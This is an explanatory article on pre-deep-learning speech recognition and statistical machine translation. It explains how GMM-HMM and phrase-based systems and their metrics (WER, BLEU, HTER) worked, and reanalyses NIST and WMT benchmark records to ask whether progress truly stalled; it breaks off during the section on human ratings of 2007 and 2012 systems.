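# Stalled error rates in speech recognition and machine translation before deep learning

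## How the old systems worked and how they were scored

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and machine translation converts text from one language into another. In the 2000s the leading research systems for both were statistical. They combined several probability models, estimated from recordings, transcripts and translated documents, and output the most probable result. During that decade many people in both fields came to think that scores had stopped improving. Neural networks then brought large gains, in speech from about 2011 and in translation from about 2014 to 2016. Both fields may have gone through a plateau that ended with a change of method. A plateau here means a run of years in which the best score on a comparable test barely moves although work and spending continue. Whether this happened in either field depends partly on what the old systems consisted of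 and partly on what the scores measured.

### From sound to words

Let Y stand for the audio and W for a string of words. The recognizer has to find the W with the highest probability given Y, written P(W|Y), which is hard to model directly. Bayes' rule turns it into P(Y|W) × P(W) / P(Y), and since P(Y) is the same for every candidate string, it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the decision rule:

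**chosen words = the W that maximises P(Y|W) × P(W)**

The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability of the audio if those words were spoken. The second, the language model, gives the probability of the words without reference to the audio. Gales and Young (2007) describe the standard design in full in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* and acknowledge that practice departs from the formula. Engineers multiply the logarithm of the language model's probability by a constant they find by trial (typically 8 to 20), add the logarithm of the acoustic model's probability, and add a penalty for each word.

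The standard recognizer built on this rule was the GMM-HMM (Gaussian mixture model and hidden Markov model). Its first stage converts the sound wave to numbers. Every 10 milliseconds, the program takes a frame, a window of about 25 milliseconds of audio, and measures the energy in some 20 frequency bands spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them. It takes the logarithms of these energies, smooths the result, and adds how fast each value is changing and how fast that rate is changing. Each frame becomes a vector of about 40 numbers, called features, so one second of speech becomes 100 vectors.

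A pronunciation dictionary then links words to phones, the basic sounds of the language. English has about 40, and the word "bat" contains three. A hidden Markov model represents each phone as a chain of usually three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in its state or moves to the next, with a fixed probability for each option. Each state has its own probability distribution over feature vectors. The states are "hidden" because only the vectors are observable. To model a sentence, the program joins phone models end to end, an approach the field called the beads-on-a-string model.

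But phones change with their neighbours. The vowels in "mood" and "cool" share a dictionary symbol but sound quite different, and the "p" in "stop that" loses its burst of air before the "th". Systems therefore used a separate model, called a triphone, for each phone in the context of its left and right neighbours. With 40 phones there are 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible triphones, or 192,000 states at three states each, and most occurred too rarely in any training set for reliable estimates. So the builders used decision trees to pool similar states. For each state of each phone, a tree split the contexts with yes-or-no questions (is the right neighbour a nasal?), and all contexts that ended at the same leaf shared one set of parameters. These shared units are called tied triphone states, or senones. Young (2001), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, put their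 number at 5,000 to 10,000 in a typical large system. The tree also supplied a model for triphones that never occurred in the training data.

Each tied state needs a formula that turns a feature vector into a score. A single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to 40 dimensions, has only one peak, whereas men and women, or speakers with different accents, produce the same sound in several distinct clusters. The GMM-HMM therefore uses a weighted sum of Gaussians:

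**b(y) = c₁N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + c_M N(y; μ_M, Σ_M)**

Here y is the feature vector, each N is one Gaussian with its own mean μ and variances Σ, and the weights c add up to one. Young says a typical system used 10 to 32 Gaussians per state, or 50,000 to 320,000 in total, each with about 40 means and 40 variances. Most systems ignored correlations between the features within each Gaussian to keep the computation manageable.

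Training required only ordinary transcripts of the recordings, without labels for each state. It started from a crude model in which every state had the same means. An algorithm computed the probability that each state had produced each frame, then re-estimated the means and variances as averages weighted by those probabilities. It repeated these steps until the model settled, and each round either raised the probability of the training data or left it unchanged.

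The language model is an n-gram model, a table of counts of word sequences in the training text. It assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the previous n − 1 words, with n between two and four. For a trigram (n = 3), the probability of "noise" after "stop that" is the number of times "stop that noise" occurs divided by the number of times "stop that" occurs. Many valid three-word sequences never occur in the training text, so the model takes a little probability from rare sequences that do occur and spreads it over those that don't, in proportion to the counts for shorter sequences.

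Finally the decoder has to search. The possible word strings are far too many to score one by one, but the hidden Markov model allows a shortcut, the Viterbi algorithm: for every state at every frame, it keeps only the best path that leads there. If φ_j(t) is the probability of the best path ending in state j at frame t, and a_ij the probability of moving from state i to state j, then

**φ_j(t) = max over i of [φ_i(t−1) × a_ij] × b_j(y_t)**

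At the last frame, the program traces the best-scoring path back to recover the words. Real decoders also discard unpromising paths during the search, and can store many of the best alternatives in a compact network called a lattice for a second evaluation.

Young warned that a system built exactly to the basic plan would perform rather poorly. One reason is that the plan treats each frame as statistically independent of all the others, given the state, although successive 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds share more than half their audio. The rate-of-change features were added to compensate for this. Other additions rescaled the frequency axis to allow for the length of a speaker's vocal tract, shifted the Gaussians towards the voice in the recording, or trained the model to favour the correct transcript over its competitors instead of merely fitting the data. Multi-pass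 adaptive systems combined these techniques. They decoded the audio several times, adjusted to each speaker between passes, and often combined several models. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, describe a 2004 system that ran ten times slower than real time and used each recognizer's output to adapt the next. One of the acoustic models they report had 849,000 Gaussians and 66.2 million parameters. Single-pass systems decoded the audio only once, so a difference in error rate between the two kinds of system can reflect the extra processing as well as the quality of the models.

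Young wrote in 2001 that the basic framework had not changed significantly in ten years, although refinements within it had brought steady progress. He and Gales wrote almost the same thing six years later. Even the first neural systems to overtake the GMM-HMM kept most of its structure. These hybrid recognizers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network but kept the hidden Markov model, the tied states, the language model and the search.

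### From one language to another

Statistical machine translation (SMT) used the same rule. It translated a foreign sentence f into English by choosing the English sentence e that maximised P(f|e) × P(e). The language model P(e) was again an n-gram table. The translation model P(f|e) was new, and in the leading version of the 2000s its units were phrases. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compares several ways of building a phrase-based translation model and shows the whole procedure.

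Building the translation system begins with a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, here taken from the proceedings of the European Parliament. A program first estimates which words correspond to each other. The alignment models link each foreign word to at most one English word, so the builders run the alignment in both directions, German to English and English to German. A heuristic starts with the links found in both runs, which are reliable but few, and adds neighbouring links from the larger, noisier set found in either run.

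The program then collects from each aligned sentence pair every pair of phrases whose words link only to each other. A phrase here is any run of consecutive words, grammatical or not. For example, the German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") has to be translated as "there is", though neither is a unit in a parse tree. When Koehn and colleagues allowed only grammatical units, they lost over 80% of the phrase pairs and the translations got worse. The program estimates each pair's probability as a relative frequency. If it collected "there is" 100 times, 60 of them paired with "es gibt", then P("es gibt" | "there is") is 0.6. The phrase table lists the pairs with their probabilities. With phrases of up to four words, 320,000 sentence pairs yielded about 3.2 million distinct entries. Allowing phrases longer than three words hardly improved the translations.

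Word order needs a separate model. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Machine Translation Part III* (2005) uses the sentence "Morgen fliege ich nach Kanada zur Konferenz", or "Tomorrow I will fly to the conference in Canada". The German is divided into five phrases: Morgen (word 1), fliege (2), ich (3), nach Kanada (4–5) and zur Konferenz (6–7). English needs them in the order Morgen, ich, fliege, zur Konferenz, nach Kanada. The simpler of two reordering models that Koehn and colleagues give multiplies the score by α, a number below one, for every word skipped forwards or backwards between the end of one phrase and the start of the next. The jumps here are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 words, so the correct English order multiplies the score by α¹⁰, while keeping the German order leaves it unchanged. This model uses no German or English grammar, so the language model has to favour the English order strongly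 enough to outweigh the penalty. Christoph Tillmann of IBM proposed a variant that learns from data by counting how often each phrase pair stands to the left or right of the one before it.

The decoder builds the English sentence from left to right. It picks some untranslated foreign words, appends one of their translations from the phrase table, updates the score and marks the words as done. It groups partial translations by the number of foreign words they cover and keeps only the best in each group. This method is called beam search. Koehn and colleagues found that keeping 100 per group was enough, and their decoder translated 1,755 short sentences in about ten minutes on a 2 GHz computer.

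Some components are more reliable than others, so the score also contains adjustable weights. Koehn and colleagues multiplied the score by a constant, usually above one, for every English word, to offset a bias toward short output. They raised another component, a check on how well the individual words inside a phrase pair translate each other, to a power of about 0.25. Later systems gave every component a weight. Researchers usually set these weights by translating a set of held-out sentences repeatedly and adjusting the weights until BLEU, the automatic score the field also used to evaluate its systems, stopped rising. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) ran the same kind of optimisation with altered versions of BLEU as the target.

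### Word error rate and the telephone tests

The score for a recognizer is its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts the words that the recognizer replaced (substitutions), missed (deletions) and added (insertions):

**WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference**

Suppose a speaker says "the last train to Boston leaves at nine this evening" and the recognizer outputs "and the last train to Austin leaves nine this evening". The recognizer inserted "and", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and deleted "at". Three errors over the ten words spoken give a word error rate (WER) of 30%, although eight of the ten words are right. Insertions count as errors but don't lengthen the reference, so WER can exceed 100% if the output is bad enough. WER also counts all errors equally, so missing "at" raises it as much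 as getting the city wrong.

Most of the record for speech recognition comes from tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sent the same recordings to every participating laboratory and scored the returned transcripts with its own software, after mapping variant spellings and hesitations such as "uh-huh" to common forms. In its March 2000 test of telephone conversations, Cambridge University's system had a word error rate (WER) of 25.4% on 42,993 reference words, made up of 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions (NIST, 2000). Nearly 65% of the utterances contained at least one error.

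The recordings in that test, known as Hub5 2000, came from two collections. Switchboard consists of telephone conversations in American English between strangers who had been given a topic, and CallHome is a second, harder set of calls. The test contains 2.1 hours of Switchboard and 1.6 hours of CallHome, with 40 speakers and between 21,000 and 22,000 words in each (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015, *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*). The Cambridge system of 2000 had an error rate of 25.4% on the whole test and 19.3% on Switchboard, which implies about 31% on CallHome. Most later papers quote only the Switchboard figure, so the same system can appear in the literature with either 19.3% or 25.4%, and a reader could mistake the difference for progress.

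The training data changed over the years too. Saon and colleagues used 262 hours from the first Switchboard collection and 1,698 hours from a later collection, Fisher. Chen and colleagues say that Fisher volunteers received a modest payment to discuss subjects such as health or terrorism with each other. NIST used new test recordings in 2003 and 2004. A new test set can be easier or harder than the last, so it is safest to compare the old and new systems on the same recordings.

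Chen and colleagues compared two systems on the 2003 test set. The best system of 2003 had a WER of 20.4%, and IBM's 2004 system had a WER of 16.1%. The absolute reduction is 4.3 percentage points. The relative reduction is 4.3 / 20.4, or about 21%, which means the newer system removed about a fifth of the older one's errors. Both figures are correct, but a constant relative reduction produces shrinking absolute gains. If each generation of systems removes 20% of the remaining errors, a WER of 40% falls to 32%, then to 25.6%, then to about 20.5%, and the absolute gains shrink from 8 points to 6.4 to 5.1. On a chart with an ordinary percentage axis, this steady relative progress looks like a slowdown. People who claim that progress stalled tend to rely on such charts, while people who claim a breakthrough usually report relative reductions.

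### BLEU, HTER and the translation tests

Translation has no single correct answer, which makes it harder to score. BLEU compares the system's output with one or more human translations and measures how many word sequences they share:

**BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼**

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c the output length. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the words it was most likely to get right.

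For example, the reference might be "the committee will meet again on Monday morning in Brussels" (ten words) and the output "the committee shall meet on Monday morning in Brussels" (nine words).

| Sequence length | Matches | Sequences in the output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 9 | 0.889 |
| 2 words | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| 3 words | 3 | 7 | 0.429 |
| 4 words | 2 | 6 | 0.333 |

The product of the precisions is 0.0794, and its fourth root is 0.531. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 10/9) = 0.895, gives a BLEU score of 0.475, or 47.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The same output has one substitution and one deletion, so its WER is 20%. BLEU penalizes this output more heavily because one changed word breaks every longer sequence that contains it. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, since many single sentences share no four-word sequence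 with the reference and would score zero. They report gains in BLEU points, which are absolute differences.

HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, measures how much a fluent speaker has to edit a system's output for it to read well and have the same meaning as the reference translation. The score is the number of edits divided by the average number of words in the original references. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a block of words of any length.

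*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) uses an example to show why the human editor matters. The reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the system's output reads "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the output into exactly that reference takes one move, two substitutions and one insertion, which is 4 edits over 13 words, or 31%. An editor who cares only about meaning and fluency would just insert "American", which is 1 edit over 13 words, or about 8%. But the editing took the study's annotators three to seven minutes per sentence. HTER became the official measure in GALE, a large US research programme of the later 2000s, after trial runs at NIST, which Przybocki, Sanders and Le (2006) reported in *Edit Distance*.

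Most BLEU scores on record come from two series of public tests. NIST evaluated translation into English, mostly from Arabic and Chinese, and its 2004 Arabic test had four reference translations for each sentence. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), an academic meeting that began in 2006, ran a yearly shared task that mainly covered translation between English and other European languages and usually had one reference per sentence. An output has more chances to match four references than one, so a system that scored 45 in a NIST test did not necessarily translate better than one that scored 25 at WMT.

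## The benchmark record in speech recognition, 1992 to 2010

In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM summarized the record for telephone conversation with three word error rates: 43% in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000, and 15.2% for IBM in 2004. Each figure comes from a different set of recordings, and a change of recordings could alter the error rate by more than two years of research did. The apparent sharp slowdown, from a relative fall of about 15% a year up to 2000 to only about 5% a year after that, may therefore partly reflect the different recordings.

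### Where the three figures come from

The 43% figure comes from an April 1995 evaluation. According to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, it was the best result with speaker adaptation, and the best without it was 50%. Earlier scores on Switchboard were far worse. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) reports that the first published score, from 1993, was about 78%. However, the researchers who produced it were mainly trying to identify topics and speakers, and had trained on only a small part of the collection. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, cites a later figure near 67%, from a recognizer that was among the best of its time on sentences read aloud from newspapers. He credits more training data and better adaptation and modelling for the subsequent fall to roughly 40%.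 Some of the steep early decline is therefore to be expected when a field first turns to a new task. Lippmann put the error rate of human transcribers on the same kind of calls at about 4%.

The 19.3% is Cambridge's score on the Switchboard part of the March 2000 test. The 15.2% comes from the October 2004 evaluation, for which NIST used new recordings. Scores varied with the choice of recordings even within that round. A joint system from the US company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI scored 13.5% on a separate "progress test" (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005, *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*).

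### How changes of test distorted the trend

In the autumn of 1997, NIST tested recognizers on calls from Switchboard-II, a newer collection of conversations, and CallHome, in which people phoned family and close friends and talked about whatever they liked. BBN had the lowest overall error rate in ISIP's table of results, at 44.9%. That figure averages two very different results, since the best score was 35.1% on Switchboard-II and 53.7% on CallHome. Neither score is comparable with the 43% of 1995, so a chart of headline scores would be misleading in showing no progress between 1995 and 1997.

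The next change in test recordings exaggerated the recognizers' improvement. Cambridge's system had an error rate of 39.5% in the September 1998 evaluation, and its successor had 25.4% in March 2000. Hain, Woodland and colleagues also ran the 2000 system on the 1998 recordings, and reported an error rate of 35.0% in *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*. The better system therefore accounted for only 4.5 points of the 14.1-point drop, and easier recordings accounted for the other 9.6. The researchers suggest that the Switchboard speakers in the 2000 test hesitated and restarted less, and that the lines were less noisy.

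The Switchboard test recordings became harder again in 2002. Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002), in *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System*, ran three successive Cambridge systems on the Switchboard recordings from the 2000 test. The error rate fell from 19.3% for the 2000 system to 18.3% for the 2001 system and 16.4% for the 2002 system, so the 2002 system made 15% fewer errors than the 2000 system on the same audio. On the new Switchboard recordings that NIST introduced in 2002, however, the 2002 system scored 19.8%. Anyone who compared only the official Switchboard scores for 2000 (19.3%) and 2002 (19.8%) might well have concluded that the technology had stopped improving.

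The 16.4% in this comparison might partly reflect tuning to a familiar test, because Cambridge had used the 2000 recordings while developing its 2002 system. The system's first pass allows a rough check, because it still relied on models from 1998, which predate both sets of recordings. Its error rate on Switchboard rose from 31.7% on the old recordings to 35.6% on the new ones, so the new ones were harder. The full development set also contained Switchboard-II and mobile phone calls. Across all three sources, the first pass did worse on the new recordings (44.0% against 42.1%), while the complete system did slightly better (23.9% against 24.2%). If the gains had come mainly from tuning, the complete system should have worsened more than the first pass.

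### Improvement on identical recordings

Each row below compares an older and a newer system on the same audio.

| Systems compared | Recordings | Older system's WER | Newer system's WER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, September 1998 and March 2000 | 1998 test | 39.5% | 35.0% | 11% (about 8% a year) |
| Cambridge, 2000 and 2001 | Switchboard part of the 2000 test | 19.3% | 18.3% | 5% |
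| Cambridge, 2001 and 2002 | Switchboard part of the 2000 test | 18.3% | 16.4% | 10% |
| Best system of 2003 and IBM, 2004 | 2003 test | 20.4% | 16.1% | 21% |

An earlier improvement was also large. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (1999) describe Cambridge's 1998 system as almost 20% better than its 1997 predecessor. Cambridge first entered these evaluations in 1997, so some of that gain may have been catching up.

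The last row of the table covers EARS, a large US research programme. Its 21% reduction comes from *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, by Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues. Even with no entry for 2002 to 2003, compounding the Cambridge gains of 2000 to 2002 with the IBM gain of 2003 to 2004 gives about a third fewer errors. The drop from 19.3 to 15.2 in Saon's three headline figures is a reduction of only 21%. The compounded estimate is rough because it combines results from different laboratories and recordings, and a relative gain on one test may not carry over in full to another. But it suggests faster progress after 2000 than Saon's figures do.

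These gains came from changes within the GMM-HMM framework. Part of the 2002 improvement came from minimum phone error, a new way of training the Gaussians that rewards a model for each correct phone rather than only for a fully correct sentence, as the previous method did. When Woodland and colleagues tested it on the 1998 recordings with a simple triphone system, the error rate was 45.6% with ordinary training, 41.8% with the previous method and 40.8% with the new one. They also found a better way to compress the feature vectors and added 17 hours of mobile phone speech to the training data. Each change brought a modest gain, and Hain and his co-authors noted in 2003 that such gains rarely add up in full when combined.

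Some of the progress made systems faster rather than more accurate. Cambridge's full system of 2001 took about 300 times as long as the audio lasted. A stripped-down system of 2002 took only ten times as long as the audio and had a similar overall error rate on the development recordings, 27.0% compared with 27.3% for the 2001 system. The 15.2% error rate of 2004 also reflects a gain in speed, because IBM's system of that year ran at about ten times real time, while Cambridge's full system of 2002 ran at 320 times. Limiting the 2002 system to ten times real time raised its error rate on that year's test from 23.9% to 27.2%. Faster computers explain part of the change in running times, but a chart of error rates leaves out any improvement that a laboratory used to make its system faster.

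The best score can also hide a lack of progress elsewhere in the field. For the March 2000 test, Dragon Systems, a US speech company, submitted results from its 1998 recognizer, and NIST scored them alongside the new systems. Dragon's error rate was 30.0%, compared with 29.0% for AT&T, 29.1% for BBN and 30.2% for the research institute SRI. Only Cambridge, at 25.4%, clearly did better than the 1998 recognizer. A researcher at one of the other laboratories could reasonably have felt that the field was barely moving, even though the best score was improving.

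### The NIST chart, curve by curve

NIST plotted the best results from its tests on a single chart, which became the usual picture of progress in the field. Harper reproduces the May 2009 edition in *Babel*, which presents a new speech programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The chart has a logarithmic axis, with equal distances from 100% to 10% and from 10% to 1%, so steady relative progress appears as a straight line. A band from 2% to 4% marks the range of human transcription error. Each kind of speech has its own curve, and most cover only a few years.

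The oldest curves are for read speech. They are labelled with vocabulary sizes of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words, and there are separate curves for noise and for varied microphones. Some of the values come from Lippmann's survey. On a 1,000-word task of queries to a naval database, error rates fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% in about four years. The laboratories then moved on to sentences from business newspapers. In the 1995 evaluation, the best recognizer, with a vocabulary of 65,000 words, had an error rate of 6.6% with a good microphone close to the speaker's mouth and about 24% with a cheap one. A committee of human listeners had an error rate below 1% in both conditions. The task was still far from solved when the sponsors replaced it with radio and television news, which included spontaneous speech, music and background noise.

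Error rates on broadcast news accordingly started higher. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the best error rate as 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998, a relative reduction of 17%. NIST also set a separate task for systems that took less than ten times the length of the audio, and the best of these scored 16.1% in 1998. The chart has different curves for unlimited time, ten times real time and real time, so switching from one curve to another can raise the error rate even if the recognizers are no worse. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* dates the separate broadcast news series to 1996 to 1999, after which news became part of a broader series called Rich Transcription. News recognition was still improving near the end of the news benchmarks. *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports that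 BBN's errors on its development recordings fell by around 22% between 2003 and 2004, mostly through additional training data.

English telephone speech has four curves, one for each collection of calls: Switchboard, Switchboard-II, Switchboard Cellular and Fisher. The Cambridge systems were tested on three of these collections, so their results help separate the difficulty of the calls from the quality of the recognizer. The 2000 system had an error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard, 32.5% on Switchboard-II and 33.2% on Switchboard Cellular, which consists of mobile phone calls. A chart that moved from Switchboard to either of the other two would have jumped by at least 13 points with no change in the recognizer. By 2002 the three error rates were 16.4%, 29.2% and 27.4%. The mobile phone error rate had fallen by 17%, the largest relative reduction of the three.

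Conversation is harder to recognize than speech read aloud, even when the words are the same. Lippmann reports an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which people held Switchboard-like conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recognizer's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Recognizers could also do worse on types of material they had not been trained on. Zweig, in *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, compared recognizers on voicemail and on Switchboard, and described them as brittle when moved between domains. Methods seem to have transferred better than trained models. Saon and colleagues say that techniques first developed on Switchboard generally also worked on other tasks.

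The original NIST series also included meetings, but Harper's copy has no curve for them. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists every round of that series. The first round, in April 2002, covered news, telephone calls and meetings in English. The rounds of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only English meetings, in conference rooms and, at first, lecture rooms. These rounds continued to test English recognizers but added no points to the telephone curves.

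Error rates were still falling on every English telephone and news collection with same-test figures when its tests ended. The closest to a pause was a 5% gain on Switchboard between 2000 and 2001. Progress appears to stop in the chart because sponsors retired a task, introduced a harder collection or limited the computing time.

### After October 2004

NIST last tested the transcription of English telephone conversations in October 2004. In 2006 it tested keyword search in recorded speech, including English conversations. The scores from that test are based on how many occurrences of a search term a system finds and how many false alarms it raises, and they can't be converted into word error rates. There are therefore no official results for English telephone transcription from 2005 to 2010. On a chart that runs to 2011, a curve that stops in 2004 for lack of tests can easily be mistaken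 for one that levelled off.

Even without new evaluations, anyone with the recordings from the 2000 test could have kept measuring the progress of GMM-HMM systems, because NIST had released the reference transcripts and its scoring scripts. But laboratories no longer had the common deadline and shared new test set that had made them run their best systems side by side. According to Saon and colleagues, Switchboard became the standard testbed for published results after a 2011 paper demonstrated the advantage of neural networks on it. This suggests that fewer groups were competing on the test in the years just before, so the lack of record scores may partly reflect fewer attempts.

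There is some evidence for a real stall. Saon and colleagues call 2004 "the height of technological development for GMM-based systems", and their short history goes straight from IBM's result of that year to neural networks. They worked at a laboratory that had built leading systems of both kinds, and would probably have known of a much better GMM-HMM score from the years between. But the passage is only a few sentences in the introduction to a paper about something else, and the 2004 system it singles out was IBM's own. It supports the view that there was no famous improvement, but it doesn't show whether progress stopped completely or errors kept falling by 3% or 4% a year, which would have removed between a sixth and a fifth of the remaining errors over six years.

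Speech recognition kept improving after 2001, the year later commentators chose as the point where accuracy flat-lined. On fixed recordings, the best recognizers improved by about 10% in the following year and by 21% between 2003 and 2004. Progress had been slower between 1998 and 2001, at roughly 5% to 8% a year, so an observer in 2001 had some reason for pessimism. If there was a plateau, it began after October 2004. The evaluations had stopped by then, and there are no comparable scores for English telephone speech between 2005 and 2010 that could confirm it. The old systems certainly still had room to improve, since IBM's error rate of 15.2% was nearly four times the 4% that Lippmann gave for human transcribers.

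## The benchmark record in machine translation, 2001 to 2014

Machine translation has scores from different years on the same test material, which English telephone speech lacks after 2004. NIST kept one set of Arabic and Chinese documents secret and had laboratories translate it in 2008, 2009 and 2012. The best Arabic score rose by more than seven BLEU points over those four years, and the best Chinese score by about three. In a separate study of European languages, people rated the best systems of 2007 and 2012. The average gain was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, although most of it depends on a correction for harder texts.

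### The official scores

NIST's list of benchmarks dates its translation tests to 2001, although the evaluation plan from NIST (2002) calls the 2002 round the first in the series. Early progress was fast enough to see without a metric. The blog post *Progress in Machine Translation* reproduces a slide by Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work. The slide compares 2002 and 2003 translations of a news item. The 2002 version begins "insistent Wednesday may recurred her trips to Libya tomorrow for flying". The post credits the improvement to the switch from word-based to phrase-based models. If that is right, a change of method within statistical translation had already brought a jump in quality. But this is one example, and it comes from the agency that funded the research.

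The official scores look much flatter from 2005 on. The table shows each year's best BLEU score on newswire among systems that followed NIST's limits on training data. Newswire was the only kind of text that every round included.

| Year | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| 2006 | 48.1 | 34.9 |
| 2008 | 51.6 | 36.8 |
| 2009 | 56.7 | no new test |

Between 2005 and 2008 the best Arabic score rose by 0.3 points and the best Chinese score by 1.5. Someone who followed only these figures could reasonably have concluded that statistical translation had stalled within a few years of its first successes.

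However, the articles and other conditions changed every time. NIST (2005) used only newswire, while NIST (2006) added newsgroup posts and transcripts of television broadcasts. Google's Arabic system, the best in both years, scored 48.1 on newswire in 2006, 37.8 on broadcast news and 32.3 on newsgroups. Its overall score fell from 51.3 to 42.8, mostly because of the new material. The number of reference translations mattered even more. In the part of the 2006 test that had one reference per sentence instead of four, the same system scored only 26.5 on newswire.

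The scoring program also changed. With four reference translations, BLEU's brevity penalty depends on which one's length is used. The program used for the NIST (2008) results took the shortest reference, and its successor took the one closest in length to the output. IBM's 2008 Arabic system scored 45.1 with the official program and 42.8 with another that already used the closest-length rule. Google's system lost only 0.3 points, so the change didn't affect all laboratories equally.

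The jump to 56.7 in 2009 is also hard to interpret. NIST (2009) took its Arabic test from material that participants in the GALE research programme had already had access to. Earlier access probably explains little of the rise, because the best team outside GALE, a French university working with the company SYSTRAN, scored 56.3 on the newswire. The articles may have been easier, or the systems better, and the official scores don't show which.

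### The same texts in 2008, 2009 and 2012

NIST's progress test avoids most of these problems. In 2008, laboratories that accepted strict handling rules received an extra set of documents, returned their translations and deleted every related file. They translated the same documents again in later rounds. The Arabic set contained about 35,000 words of newswire and web text. The BLEU scores below come from NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). They were all computed the same way, because NIST rescored the 2008 translations with the newer scoring program.

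| Laboratory | Source language | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | Arabic | 41.9* | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| University of Southern California | Arabic | 40.3* | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| University of Le Mans | Arabic | 41.1 | – | 46.4 |
| BBN | Chinese | 30.6* | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| University of Southern California | Chinese | 29.9* | 32.3 | 31.9 |
| National Research Council Canada | Chinese | 24.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 |

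*Combined output of several systems.

The Arabic scores show no sign of a plateau. BBN had the highest score in the table every year. It gained 1.9 points from 2008 to 2009 and another 5.7 from 2009 to 2012, which is also 1.9 a year. If anything, these gains understate BBN's improvement, because its 2008 entry merged the output of several systems and its 2012 entry was a single system. Le Mans, which entered a single system in both years, gained 5.3 points.

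The field's best Arabic score may have improved less than BBN's did, because Google and IBM are missing from these results. On the public Arabic test of 2008, Google scored 2.2 points above BBN. If its lead on the secret documents was similar, the best score in 2008 was about 44, and the gain by 2012 was closer to 5.5 points than to 7.6. That would still be well over a point a year, and Google may also have improved by 2012.

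Progress was slower in Chinese. The best score rose by 1.7 points between 2008 and 2009, but by less than 1.5 over the next three years. The University of Southern California's score fell slightly after 2009. BBN's score rose from 34.8 to 38.7 on newswire but fell from 27.0 to 24.4 on web text, so its overall score rose only slightly. The Canadian laboratory gained almost nine points in four years and took first place, but much of that gain was catching up with its competitors. Missing competitors are less of a concern for Chinese than for Arabic, because BBN had tied for first place on the public Chinese test of 2008.

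In Arabic too, the laboratories that started furthest behind improved most. The University of Amsterdam rose from 28.2 in 2009 to 46.4 in 2012, more than its weak first entry would have suggested. By 2012, all six laboratories with an earlier Arabic score scored between 44.0 and 49.5.

These results can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods. Under NIST's data limits in 2005 and 2006, systems could train on anything in a central catalogue by a cut-off date, and the 2006 cut-off was 14 months later than the 2005 one. If later rounds followed the same practice, the 2012 systems had more training data as well as four more years of research behind them. This doesn't matter much for whether progress stalled, because statistical translation was supposed to improve partly through more data. NIST (2009) also cautioned that laboratories could have trouble processing older test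 sets, which makes comparisons between laboratories less reliable than measurements of one laboratory's progress.

### Human ratings of the best systems of 2007 and 2012

WMT, the yearly workshop for European languages, had no equivalent of the secret documents. Its official measure was human ranking of sentences rather than a score, as Koehn, Callison-Burch and Schroeder reminded participants in 2009. A ranking shows which of that year's systems people preferred, but not whether the winner was better than the winner five years earlier. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) therefore collected new ratings for the translations of the best system from each of WMT 2007 and WMT 2012 for seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish in both directions with English, and Czech to English.

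The judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and had to be native speakers of the language they were reading. They saw one translation at a time, without the original sentence, and rated it by moving a slider on an unmarked 100-point scale. For fluency, they rated how far they agreed that the text was fluent English (or French, German or Spanish). For adequacy, they also saw a human reference translation and rated how well the system's output expressed the reference's meaning.

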